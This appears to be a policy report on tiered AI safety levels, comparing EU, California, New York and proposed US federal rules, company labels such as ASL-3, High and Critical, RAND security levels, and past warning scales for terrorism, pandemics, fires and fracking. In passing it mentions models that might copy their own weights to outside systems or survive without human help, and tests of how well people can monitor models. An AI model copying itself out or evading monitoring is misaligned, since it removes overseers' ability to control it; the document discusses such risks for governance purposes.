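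The bill's coverage narrowed as it went through the legislature. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department recommends updates to the definitions each year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Only the legislature can act on them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify as large developers.

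### Two attempts to ban unreasonable risk

California had tried a stricter design the year before. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also has a size threshold but does not include the ban on release.

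The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, similarly barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the developers' duties became lighter after pressure from the technology industry. The amended law, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, borrows much of its text from California's and appears to omit the ban.

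The two bans that did not become law would have limited residual risk rather than set red lines. Neither put a number on "unreasonable" risk, so the developer would have made the first judgment and a court might have reviewed it later. A developer could also have made a risk reasonable by adding safeguards. The bans would still have given the state a direct reason to act against a dangerous release. Under the laws that passed, the state has to find a false statement, a missing report or a breach of the company's own framework.

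The amendments also changed whom New York's law covers. The original test combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers agreed to replace the cost test with $500 million in revenue and to lower the penalties. The law firm Davis Polk describes the result as "two-tiered requirements", with the heaviest duties on large developers. The tiers apply to companies rather than to levels of danger, so a large developer has the same duties under the law whether its newest model is harmless or could help build a weapon.

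New York may become stricter than California without a new statute. Its law lets a new state office write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must register with the office by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and the state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce it. Governor Hochul has said that the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch can stop a system, but someone would still have to decide when to use it.

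### Three federal proposals with blocking powers

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would go further than the state laws by letting the federal government block dangerous models. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

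The proposals differ in the rules that accompany the blocking power. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers might have little guidance on what would lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

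An approval requirement and a blocking power can lead to the same decision, but they have different defaults. If the regulator does nothing, a model that needs approval stays off the market, while a model that the government may block goes on sale. Requiring approval is therefore safer when the regulator is short of staff, but it makes developers of harmless models wait.

Timing could matter as much as the powers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but OpenAI went from its first model at the High level in cybersecurity to its first at the Critical level in seven months.

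### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The federal government had already stopped a developer without using any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes this and related actions as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order in June had called only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

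The stop was all-or-nothing for the two models. It worked in that Anthropic had to comply and could not restore them on its own authority, but customers who used the models for harmless work lost access along with anyone who might have misused them. The government took a more graduated approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released to a limited group at the government's request.

The order was not a conditional commitment, because developers had no published threshold from which to learn in advance what to avoid. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). A rival developer could not look up which capability or missing safeguard would lead to the same treatment. The public also could not tell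 whether the models came back because they were safer or because officials had changed their minds.

### Why legislators choose each form

A computing threshold gives developers legal certainty. According to the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning, including the allocation of computing power, so a developer can know before it starts whether the model will pass the threshold. Once it knows, it has to notify the AI Office within two weeks. A developer can't know a model's capability tier that early, because evaluators have to test the model first.

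Tiers help make rules proportionate, so that the burden matches the danger. EU law requires the code to be proportionate, and SB 53's findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Legislators have mostly pursued proportionality by setting one threshold for coverage and letting companies above it adjust their safeguards to the risk.

Developers can evade both computing and capability thresholds. A developer near a computing threshold can stay under it by training slightly less or using more efficient methods. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a company that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first stage and 2 × 10^25 on the second is covered. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. A developer near a capability threshold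 can test its model less thoroughly, which is harder to detect because skipped tests do not leave the bills and records that computing does.

Company-written tiers also take a lot of work to supervise. If 15 developers each define three tiers for the code's four main risks, the AI Office has 180 definitions to examine, and it cannot assume that one company's second tier means the same as another's. Common tiers written into law would reduce the number to 12. But legislators would have to choose them, which would be difficult because even the companies that know most about the models have struggled to define their own.

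A ban on a practice is simpler to bring into force than duties for high-risk systems. The EU's first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, almost three years before the first high-risk duties will. The Commission says it delayed those duties because companies first need technical standards and other tools. A company needs a standard to know how accurate a hiring system must be, but not to know that it may not run a social scoring scheme.

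| Law or action | Who is covered | What they must do | When they must stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on uses | Companies and public bodies, according to how they use AI | Nothing, disclosure or strict controls, in tiers | At any of nine prohibited practices | Prohibitions and disclosure in force or starting in December; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
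| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, systemic risk | Developers presumed covered above 10^25 operations | Under the code, write tiers, at least one not yet reached | While the risk is unacceptable, or when the Commission restricts the model | Enforceable since August 2026; code voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers publish and follow a framework; tiers optional | Only if their own framework requires it | In force |
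| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Similar duties, plus registration | No general ban appears to remain | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1047 | Models costing at least $100 million in computing power | Safety plan and ability to shut down | At an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | When the government blocks a model | Proposed |
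| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Evaluations and approval before release | Until the government approves | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Accept evaluators on site and liability for harm | When the government blocks a model; possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| US export-control order | Two Anthropic models | Withdraw them | Immediately | Models restored on 1 July 2026 |

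## Do named levels work as a shared vocabulary?

A name such as "ASL-3" or "Critical" is shorthand for a definition and a set of duties that anyone can look up. This works fairly well within one company. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, outsiders could find in its framework the halt OpenAI had promised at that level and compare it with what the company did next.

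The names work much less well between companies. If one company's model is under ASL-3 and another's is rated High, a regulator cannot tell from the labels whether the two models are equally dangerous or equally well protected.

### One ability under three labels

Alder, the hypothetical model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, would have a different label at each of the three companies.

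| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Non-novel" weapons threshold, which calls for ASL-3 protections | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| What the model helps with | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and deploying it | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Reference scenarios for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack |
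| How much help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | No stated baseline | The tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Response | Filters at least as robust as the company's first ones, vetting of exempt users, continual attacks on its own safeguards, security controls | Security to a High standard; misuse safeguards to a High standard before outside release | Security level 2+ (recommended); a safety case before outside release |

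Some models would meet one company's definition and not the others', even though the definitions are worded similarly. Suppose a model is useful to a trained microbiologist with $5,000 but useless to a novice. It could reach Google's threshold, which classifies people by their resources, but it would not reach OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which classify them by training. A model that could plan the release of a pathogen but not help anyone grow it might also reach Google's threshold, which includes carrying out an attack, but not OpenAI's, which is about creating the threat, or Anthropic's, which requires help with both steps.

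The required protection also differs for roughly the same ability. ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, while Google's level 2+ includes measures against insiders, such as background checks and a dedicated team.

The names also suggest the wrong order. "Level 1" sounds like the bottom of a scale, "ASL-3" like the middle and "High" like near the top. "Critical" is more misleading, because Google calls all its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Alder's ability is therefore critical at Google but only High at OpenAI. In biology, OpenAI reserves Critical for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

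### Names for safeguards and names for abilities

These labels could not go on one scale even if the companies agreed on every definition, because they describe different things. Since October 2024, "ASL" has referred only to a group of safeguards, while "High" and "Critical" describe a model's capabilities.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, so anyone who reads "ASL-3" as a rating of ability would credit the model with a skill nobody had demonstrated. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model at OpenAI's High capability threshold is dangerous to the public, when it may have excellent filters or may never have been released outside the company. The closest OpenAI equivalent to ASL-3 is the High *standard* for safeguards, which is separate from the capability threshold of the same name.

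Some labels have no counterpart in another company's policy. Anthropic's policy does not appear to have a separate threshold for cyberattack, so the company had no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical label. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's limited release with Anthropic's earlier restrictions on Mythos. The two companies took similar precautions, but only OpenAI had a name for the level, so the fact that Astra was the first model labeled Critical is not evidence that it was more dangerous than Mythos.

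### Where the terms have spread

Companies have borrowed one another's methods more readily than one another's names. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. "Capability threshold" is probably the most widely used term. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses it as a heading for comparing the companies' policies, whatever each company calls its own levels.

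Legislators adopted the idea of tiers but left the names to developers, so a developer can comply with California's law or the EU's code of practice without calling any model High or ASL-3. Even plainer terms, such as "catastrophic risk", have more than one meaning. Anthropic uses that term in its policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and addresses the specific thresholds in California's definition in separate documents.

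The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the Critical levels at OpenAI and Meta as those companies' own, which is the safest way to use such a label. Investors may see these labels less often in future. Anthropic disclosed in its November prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, and that threshold has no ASL number under the current policy.

### How the press explained "Critical"

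OpenAI's formal definition of Critical in cybersecurity is hard to summarize in a headline. One way to meet it is to use previously unknown flaws to develop working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". On 1 September, OpenAI explained the term more simply, writing that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

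The simpler version is easier to meet. It leaves out "all severity levels", and "well-protected" systems need not be critical ones. A model that needs a person's help twice a day works without someone guiding each step, but still needs human intervention. OpenAI said that Astra met the formal threshold, so the simpler version may be only a loose paraphrase, but it is the one most news readers saw.

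Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) contains a close version of it, with the word "potentially" added. Two days earlier, Axios had written that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, "the first time any model has posed such a risk". The earlier wording turns a statement about ability into one about risk, which also depends on safeguards. It also treats one company's label as a scale for all models, whereas OpenAI had said only that Astra was the first model it was placing at this level.

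Other reports explained the label by its consequences. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026), a Reuters story, began by saying that the model was so capable that it needed additional safety measures before launch. That is also true of every High model; Critical differs in requiring extra safeguards during development.

InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) avoided both of *Axios*' errors by attributing the classification to OpenAI in its headline. Its summary was more informative than the label because it gave the evidence, which was that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and had built working exploits for them.

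These reports don't show what readers understood from the journalists' wording. Color-coded public alerts have confused people in other fields, so it would be worth testing these labels before relying on them. Researchers could describe three models as "under ASL-3", "High" and "level 1", and ask people which is the most dangerous, counting "can't tell from the labels" as the correct answer.

### Why RAND's security levels spread

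The RAND Corporation's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, have worked better as a shared vocabulary across organizations. Each level describes the kind of attacker a developer's security should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attacker to be stopped | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | With additions, as "2+", for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation |
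| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | For AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | For AI that can replace one of its AI research teams |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nowhere |

Anthropic also uses the scale. It recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons and for models that automate research.

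The scale probably spread because it describes attackers, such as criminal syndicates, that are the same whichever company they target, while what counts as "significant help" depends on who is judging. A developer can also adopt the scale without accepting a competitor's view of which models are dangerous, because RAND does not sell frontier models and its levels don't rank models.

The scale is also easy to adopt because a company can aim for SL3 with whatever controls suit its systems. Google adopted RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level, which RAND describes as informational and not a complete standard. Two companies at SL3 may therefore have quite different protections, and an outsider would have to test both to find out whether either could stop a syndicate.

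Google has already modified the scale by adding a level 2+, which covers some of the attackers in RAND's next level, SL3. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled at stealing model weights, so full SL3 security exceeds what the danger requires. The company also applies the scale to models that might copy their own weights to outside systems. It admits that RAND did not design the scale for AI research and misalignment risks, but considers it the most useful reference available.

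The relevant attacker can also change with politics. Anthropic would base the required security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. If two rival countries joined such a regime, their developers would no longer have to guard against theft by each other, and a lower level might be enough for the same model.

RAND's levels cover theft, not misuse by customers. Developers could describe filters against misuse in the same way, by the attacker they should withstand. Filters at one level might stop an amateur for an afternoon, and filters at another might stop a team of specialists for three months. Anthropic's first ASL-3 standard used something close to this by requiring that experts still fail after dozens of hours. A regulator could compare two companies' filters on such a scale even if the companies disagreed about which models needed them.

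### What the names cost

A level's name can outlast its definition or exist without one. Anthropic used the name ASL-4 for almost two and a half years without fully defining the level. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that undefined upper levels could create a false sense of safety, because numbering them implies that safeguards can keep growing along with AI. Someone who hears that ASL-4 comes after ASL-3 may reasonably assume that somebody knows what ASL-4 security would be.

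A name can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In 2023, a model with early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help would have reached ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that such early abilities did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and replaced the threshold with a checkpoint for further testing. "ASL-3" could mean different dangers in two documents written a year apart. The meaning of "High" also changed at OpenAI, where filters could lower a model's rating until 2025 but no longer can. Anyone who cites a level should also give the policy version.

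Numbered levels look more precise than they are. Kasirzadeh treats an ASL as an ordinal measure, so ASL-3 ranks above ASL-2, but the step between them could be larger or smaller than the step from ASL-3 to ASL-4. She also distinguishes validity, whether a level reflects the actual risk, from reliability, whether different evaluators would choose the same level. A shared label needs both, but companies that classify only their own models provide little evidence of reliability.

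A danger rating can work as advertising, because a model that is dangerous in this sense is also very capable. OpenAI began its safety overview for Astra by calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and in the next sentence announced that it was the company's first to reach Critical. A bank that wants to find flaws in its own software might well prefer a Critical model to a High one. This does not show that OpenAI chose the label to attract customers, and the rating led to weeks of restricted work at the company. But a company may be tempted to exaggerate when a rating brings prestige and to understate when it brings expensive duties, so outsiders can't assume that its errors always go in one direction.

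### Attempts at common tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, has given the industry common names for types of threshold but has not set common levels. Its February 2025 brief left open how developers should determine whether a model has crossed a threshold and how different types of threshold should work together.

In June 2025, Caputo and colleagues found that organizations had taken "divergent and sometimes incompatible approaches", which made it hard to add up the risk from all developers or compare their safeguards. Their memo lays the groundwork for a "gold standard" for tiers but leaves defining it to further work. Each tier would represent an amount of expected harm, and evaluators would classify a system repeatedly, starting with forecasts before training and continuing after its release.

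They describe two ways to attach safeguards to common tiers. A regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier, whatever they cost. This may be better while the science is immature or if the regulator does not trust companies to weigh costs. Alternatively, each company could have a risk budget and choose its own safeguards. In their invented example, a new refusal technique makes it 10 percent less likely that users get harmful help, at a cost of $500,000. The company could buy that technique or a cheaper one, as long as total risk fell far enough.

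Under this second approach, safeguards can move a system into a lower tier. The tier would then measure residual risk, unlike an ASL or OpenAI's capability levels. A common standard would have to specify whether a level's name refers to capability, safeguards, or residual risk, or require developers to report all three. "High capability, ASL-3 safeguards, low residual risk" is clumsier than a single label, but it would prevent most of the misreadings in the September news coverage.

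Anthropic now recommends safety arguments instead of lists of safeguards for future models, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, with different countries using similar standards of evidence.

OpenAI's proposed limits would replace named levels with a measurement that combines a model's perplexity score with a test of how well people can monitor it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the score and the monitoring test are separate judgments. It suggests checking the test's reliability directly by trying it on models built in different ways and seeing whether reviewers reach consistent decisions.

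Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the prediction scores of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. But numerical scores are also hard to compare across companies. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures its models on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of different companies' curves but not their heights. Suppose one company tests on tidy computer code and gets a perplexity of 3, while another tests an equally good model on casual web posts and gets 9. If both had promised not to go below 5, the first would have to stop and the second could continue. For the limit to mean the same thing for both, they would need to agree on one set of test passages and keep it out of their training data.

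## Why were other tiered warning scales redesigned or abandoned?

Since 2002, public authorities have redesigned or abandoned tiered scales for terrorism, pandemics, bushfires and small earthquakes. The scales failed for different reasons, only some of which apply to AI. Authorities used three of the five scales below only to inform people about a danger. England's COVID-19 tiers also restricted what people could do. Britain's fracking rule governed the company whose work caused the earthquakes, so it is the closest of the five to graduated AI safety levels.

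| Scale | Levels | Main fault | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism alerts, 2002 to 2011 | Five colors | Officials never used the lowest two, and the alerts told the public little | Two kinds of alert, and later bulletins |
| WHO influenza phases, until 2013 | Six | They measured spread, not severity | Four phases, separate from national decisions |
| England's COVID-19 tiers, 2020 | Three, then four | The top tier was too weak | National lockdowns |
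| Australia's fire danger ratings, 2009 to 2022 | Six | Most people did not understand them | Four, each with an instruction |
| Britain's fracking rule, 2012 to 2019 | Green, amber and red | Repeated pauses did not prevent a larger earthquake | A moratorium |

### Two colors that nobody used

The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Officials had repeatedly told the public to be vigilant. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, quotes one who recalled that people had no baseline for judging whether this week's threat was greater than last week's. The new system started at yellow, the third of its five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

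In practice, the five-color scale had only two levels for the country as a whole, yellow and orange. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists every change of color up to August 2006. Officials put the whole country on orange five times, for a total of 93 days, all before mid-January 2004. After that, they raised the level only for particular sectors, such as banks in New York and Washington, or public transport after the London bombings of July 2005. They used red once, for three days, and only for flights from Britain. They never used green or blue, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted while the system was under review in 2009.

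The task force that carried out that review complained, in a summary reproduced by Security Debrief, that the threat level went up more easily than it came down and that "the escalators need to run both ways." The likely reason is that an official who lowers the level just before an attack will be blamed, while one who leaves it too high for a year probably won't be. The task force proposed three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal state. Any higher alert would lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force's co-chair, William Webster, explained that the burden would fall on whoever wanted an alert to continue.

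The alerts were also too vague for most people to use. In December 2003, the government warned of possible attacks "around the holiday season and beyond" without naming a place or a method. *Homeland Security* (2004), a Government Accountability Office audit, reported that federal agencies, states and cities had questioned the information they received and the costs of responding to each alert.

Still, the task force thought the system had worked reasonably well for governments, emergency services and companies. Many of them had written plans for each color, so they knew what to do when the level changed. The public had no such plans, and the task force found public confidence in the system disturbingly low. Its members split evenly over whether to keep the colors.

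By 2011 the colors had not changed for nearly five years, and The Washington Times (2011) quoted the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, as saying that the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics." That year DHS replaced the color-coded system with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Its "elevated" alerts were for credible threats without a definite time or place, and its "imminent" alerts were for specific and impending ones. Each alert would describe the threat as fully as secrecy allowed and would expire after two weeks unless officials extended it.

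The replacement had the opposite problem: DHS issued no alerts in more than four years, although Grossman notes that the authorities foiled over twenty terrorist plots in the first year. David Heyman, a former DHS official who helped design the system, told her he thought the lack of alerts showed that warnings were reaching people through other channels. Caryn Wagner, a former head of the department's intelligence office, told her she thought the designers had not understood how intelligence works. Intelligence is seldom both credible and specific before an arrest, so a standard that requires both will seldom be met in time to warn anyone.

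After cutting its five warning levels to two, DHS had to restore a lower one. Its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* explained that no threat had reached the level required for an alert, and added a third product, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert.

DHS has used bulletins, but not consistently. Its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of cyberattacks and other threats after American strikes on Iran that June, and expired in September. When a larger war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, DHS issued nothing at first, which HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) called hard to justify. More than two weeks into the war, Salon (2026) reported that DHS still had no current advisory. Expiry dates ended the permanent alert but did not ensure that officials would issue a new warning when one was needed.

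### Counting countries instead of deaths

WHO's six-phase influenza scale depended on where a new virus was spreading. According to Medical Xpress (2013), WHO declared a pandemic once the virus was causing community outbreaks in at least two countries in one of its regions and in at least one other region. Under this rule, a virus that gave people in Mexico, the United States and Japan a mild fever would qualify, but one that killed a third of its victims in a single country would not.

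In June 2009, WHO declared that H1N1 swine flu had reached the top phase. The declaration followed the rule, but the illness turned out to be mild for most people, and critics accused WHO of causing needless alarm. In March 2011, a committee that had reviewed the response asked WHO to simplify its definition of a pandemic and to assess severity as well as spread.

In 2013, WHO cut its pandemic scale to four phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and stopped tying each country's response to the global phase. WHO (2013) explained that a phase is a kind of average across all countries. During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing, so each government should act on its own situation. WHO (2017) kept national responses separate from the global phase, and WHO made a similar change in 2020 when it dropped fixed levels from its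 laboratory biosafety manual.

WHO now considers severity in the risk assessment behind its phases, but it still defines a pandemic as the global spread of a new type of human influenza. A mild virus could therefore lead to a pandemic declaration, as in 2009, but the declaration should no longer set off the same response everywhere. Nobody knows how well this works in a real pandemic, because the phases are for influenza and the 2020 pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

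### Top levels that were too low

England adopted three tiers of COVID-19 restrictions on 14 October 2020 to replace a confusing mix of local rules. The government placed each area in a tier according to how badly the virus was spreading there. In the highest tier, people could not meet other households indoors and many pubs had to close, but schools and shops stayed open.

This was not enough, because an epidemic shrinks only when the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1. Tier 2 cut R by an estimated 2 percent, tier 3 by 10 percent, and a lockdown like Northern Ireland's, with schools closed, by 35 percent. Where R was 1.3, tier 3 would have lowered it to 1.17, so infections would have kept rising, while the lockdown would have lowered it to about 0.85. Tier 3 could stop the growth by itself only where R was already below about 1.11.

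The UK government's *Analysis of the health, economic and social effects of COVID-19* (2020) acknowledged most of this. It credited the October tiers with slowing the growth of infections in many areas and reversing it in some. But cases and hospital admissions were still growing overall, and the government imposed a national lockdown on 5 November, three weeks after the tiers began.

Officials were also slow to move areas up. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that tier 1 did not work, and called for a faster way to identify places where the epidemic was out of control. The delay mattered because the share of people infected had risen tenfold between August and October. If that took two months, infections were doubling about every 18 days, and in an area that moved up two weeks late, they would have grown by about 70 percent during the delay.

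On 2 December, the government replaced the lockdown with stronger tiers designed to keep R below 1. A more transmissible variant of the virus then spread through London and the southeast. On 20 December the government added a fourth, stricter tier and told people in it to stay at home. In early January it abandoned the tiers and locked down the whole country again.

The government then adopted a single national plan for lifting restrictions in four steps. Steps were at least five weeks apart, and ministers had to check vaccinations, hospital admissions and new variants before each one. They took the last step in July 2021, four weeks late. The plan lasted much better than the tiers had, partly because a vaccination campaign supported it.

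Australia had already found that the top level of its fire danger scale was too low. Its fire agencies rated each day's danger with an index from the 1960s, on which 100 stood for conditions like those of the disastrous 1939 fires. On 7 February 2009, the index went well past 100 in parts of Victoria, and fires killed 173 people. The top rating had covered both bad summer days and days when even a well-prepared house might not be defensible. The agencies therefore added a higher rating, called Catastrophic in most states and Code Red in Victoria, for days when people should leave.

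### Six levels that most people misunderstood

The extra rating solved a problem at the top of Australia's scale but left six levels, which was more than people could use. Governments then commissioned research on how the public understood them. Hobsons Bay City Council's *Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, a page for residents of part of Melbourne, reports that most Australians did not understand the ratings. One likely source of confusion is that a rating describes how dangerous a fire would be if one started, not how likely one is to start. A "very high" day without a fire therefore doesn't mean the forecast was wrong.

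The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *AFDRS social research report* describes the survey as the third largest piece of market research ever done in Australia. Respondents wanted three or four levels, in green, yellow, orange and red, each with a message, and preferred the names low, moderate, high and extreme.

The agencies followed most of this advice. DFES's *New Fire Danger Ratings launching on 1 September 2022*, from Western Australia's fire department, lists the four new ratings as Moderate, High, Extreme and Catastrophic. The agencies kept Catastrophic, the top rating added in response to the 2009 fires, although this went against the public's choice of names. They dropped "low" because a day with little danger needs no rating. Each level now has its own instruction. At Moderate, people should plan and prepare. At High, they should be ready to act. At Extreme, they should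 act immediately to protect life and property, and at Catastrophic, they should leave areas at risk to survive.

Each of the four levels now corresponds to a different action, which is a better reason for having four than their popularity in the survey. But the research measured what people understood and liked, not whether they leave home earlier on a Catastrophic day. A resident can understand the sign and still stay to defend the house.

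### A pause that became routine

Fracking companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas, which can make faults slip. After fracking caused small earthquakes in Lancashire in 2011, the British government introduced a traffic-light rule. If a tremor exceeded magnitude 0.5, a level too weak for anyone to feel, the company had to stop pumping.

The energy company Cuadrilla began fracking at Preston New Road, also in Lancashire, in October 2018, and soon exceeded the limit. The Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update* describes a typical case. After a tremor of magnitude 0.9 on 14 December, Cuadrilla suspended pumping for at least 18 hours, reduced the pressure in the well and kept monitoring. Pumping could resume after the Authority, which regulated the work, had compared the tremor with the plan it had approved.

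The limit satisfied neither side because it kept halting the company, but only briefly. In April 2019 the government's own advocate for shale gas resigned over the thresholds, which the advocate considered "ridiculously low" (*Moratorium hits UK hydraulic fracturing*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2019). Local opponents wanted the work to stop altogether.

Cuadrilla resumed work on 15 August 2019. Six days later, a magnitude 1.55 tremor led to another pause, Power Technology reported. UKOOG, the industry's trade body, was unworried. Its chief executive pointed out in *Statement on the micro-seismic events in Lancashire yesterday* (2019) that the operator had followed the system, suspended work and checked the well.

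On 26 August residents felt an earthquake of magnitude 2.9. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so it moved the ground about 250 times as much as a tremor at the limit, and about 22 times as much as the one five days before. Cuadrilla had not pumped anything for almost three days. The earthquake counted against two assumptions behind the rule, that small tremors would give enough warning of large ones and that stopping the pumps would stop the danger.

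The Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended* announced an open-ended suspension this time, while the regulator considered whether the company's plan was still adequate. The regulator had already commissioned four studies of the earlier tremors. As Doyle summarizes the result in *UK Government issues temporary ban on fracking*, the likely cause was a previously unidentified fault, and the regulator could not rule out larger earthquakes if the work continued. In early November 2019, the government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England.

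The UK government's *Government ends support for fracking* praised the traffic light system for letting the regulator halt work swiftly, and a 2019 ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament maintained that the regulatory framework had operated effectively. Both were right in the narrow sense that each pause happened as the rule required. But the rule tested only whether the latest tremor was above magnitude 0.5. It did not require anyone to consider, after the fifth or tenth pause, whether the company understood the rock well enough to carry on.

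The moratorium was to last until there was compelling new evidence about predicting and managing earthquakes. Cuadrilla expected to get it lifted by putting "appropriate measures" in place, which is how a company would end a pause under graduated safety levels. A year later, DrillOrDrop's *Industry evidence on earthquakes insufficient to lift year long fracking moratorium* (2020) reported that the evidence had not been enough. The government, not the company, had the power to end the moratorium, and in September 2022 a new prime minister lifted it although scientists still could not forecast the earthquakes reliably. Her successor restored it the following month.

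### Which of these faults do AI ladders share?

Public misunderstanding is the least serious of these problems for AI. An Australian fire rating fails if residents can't understand it, but the people who have to act on an AI safety level are mostly engineers, managers and regulators, who can read the definition. They are more like the American police forces and companies that had a plan for each alert color. Journalists may still misreport a level, which could distort public debate, but this does not stop a company from adding safeguards.

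AI safety scales have included levels with no action attached at both the bottom and the top. Those at the bottom did little harm, and OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels. Those at the top are harder to fix. Australia's fire agencies knew what people should do on the worst days and only had to tell them clearly. But Anthropic named ASL-4 without knowing what its safeguards would be, so better wording would not have helped.

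The unused colors on the American terrorism alert scale are a misleading precedent for AI, because officials were tempted to keep the alert level too high, while AI developers are tempted to keep their safety levels too low. Having alerts lapse after 15 days was a sensible remedy for terrorism warnings, but it would be a bad one for AI. An equivalent remedy for AI would raise the level by default, for example by treating a model as having reached the next level if the company has not finished testing it within 30 days.

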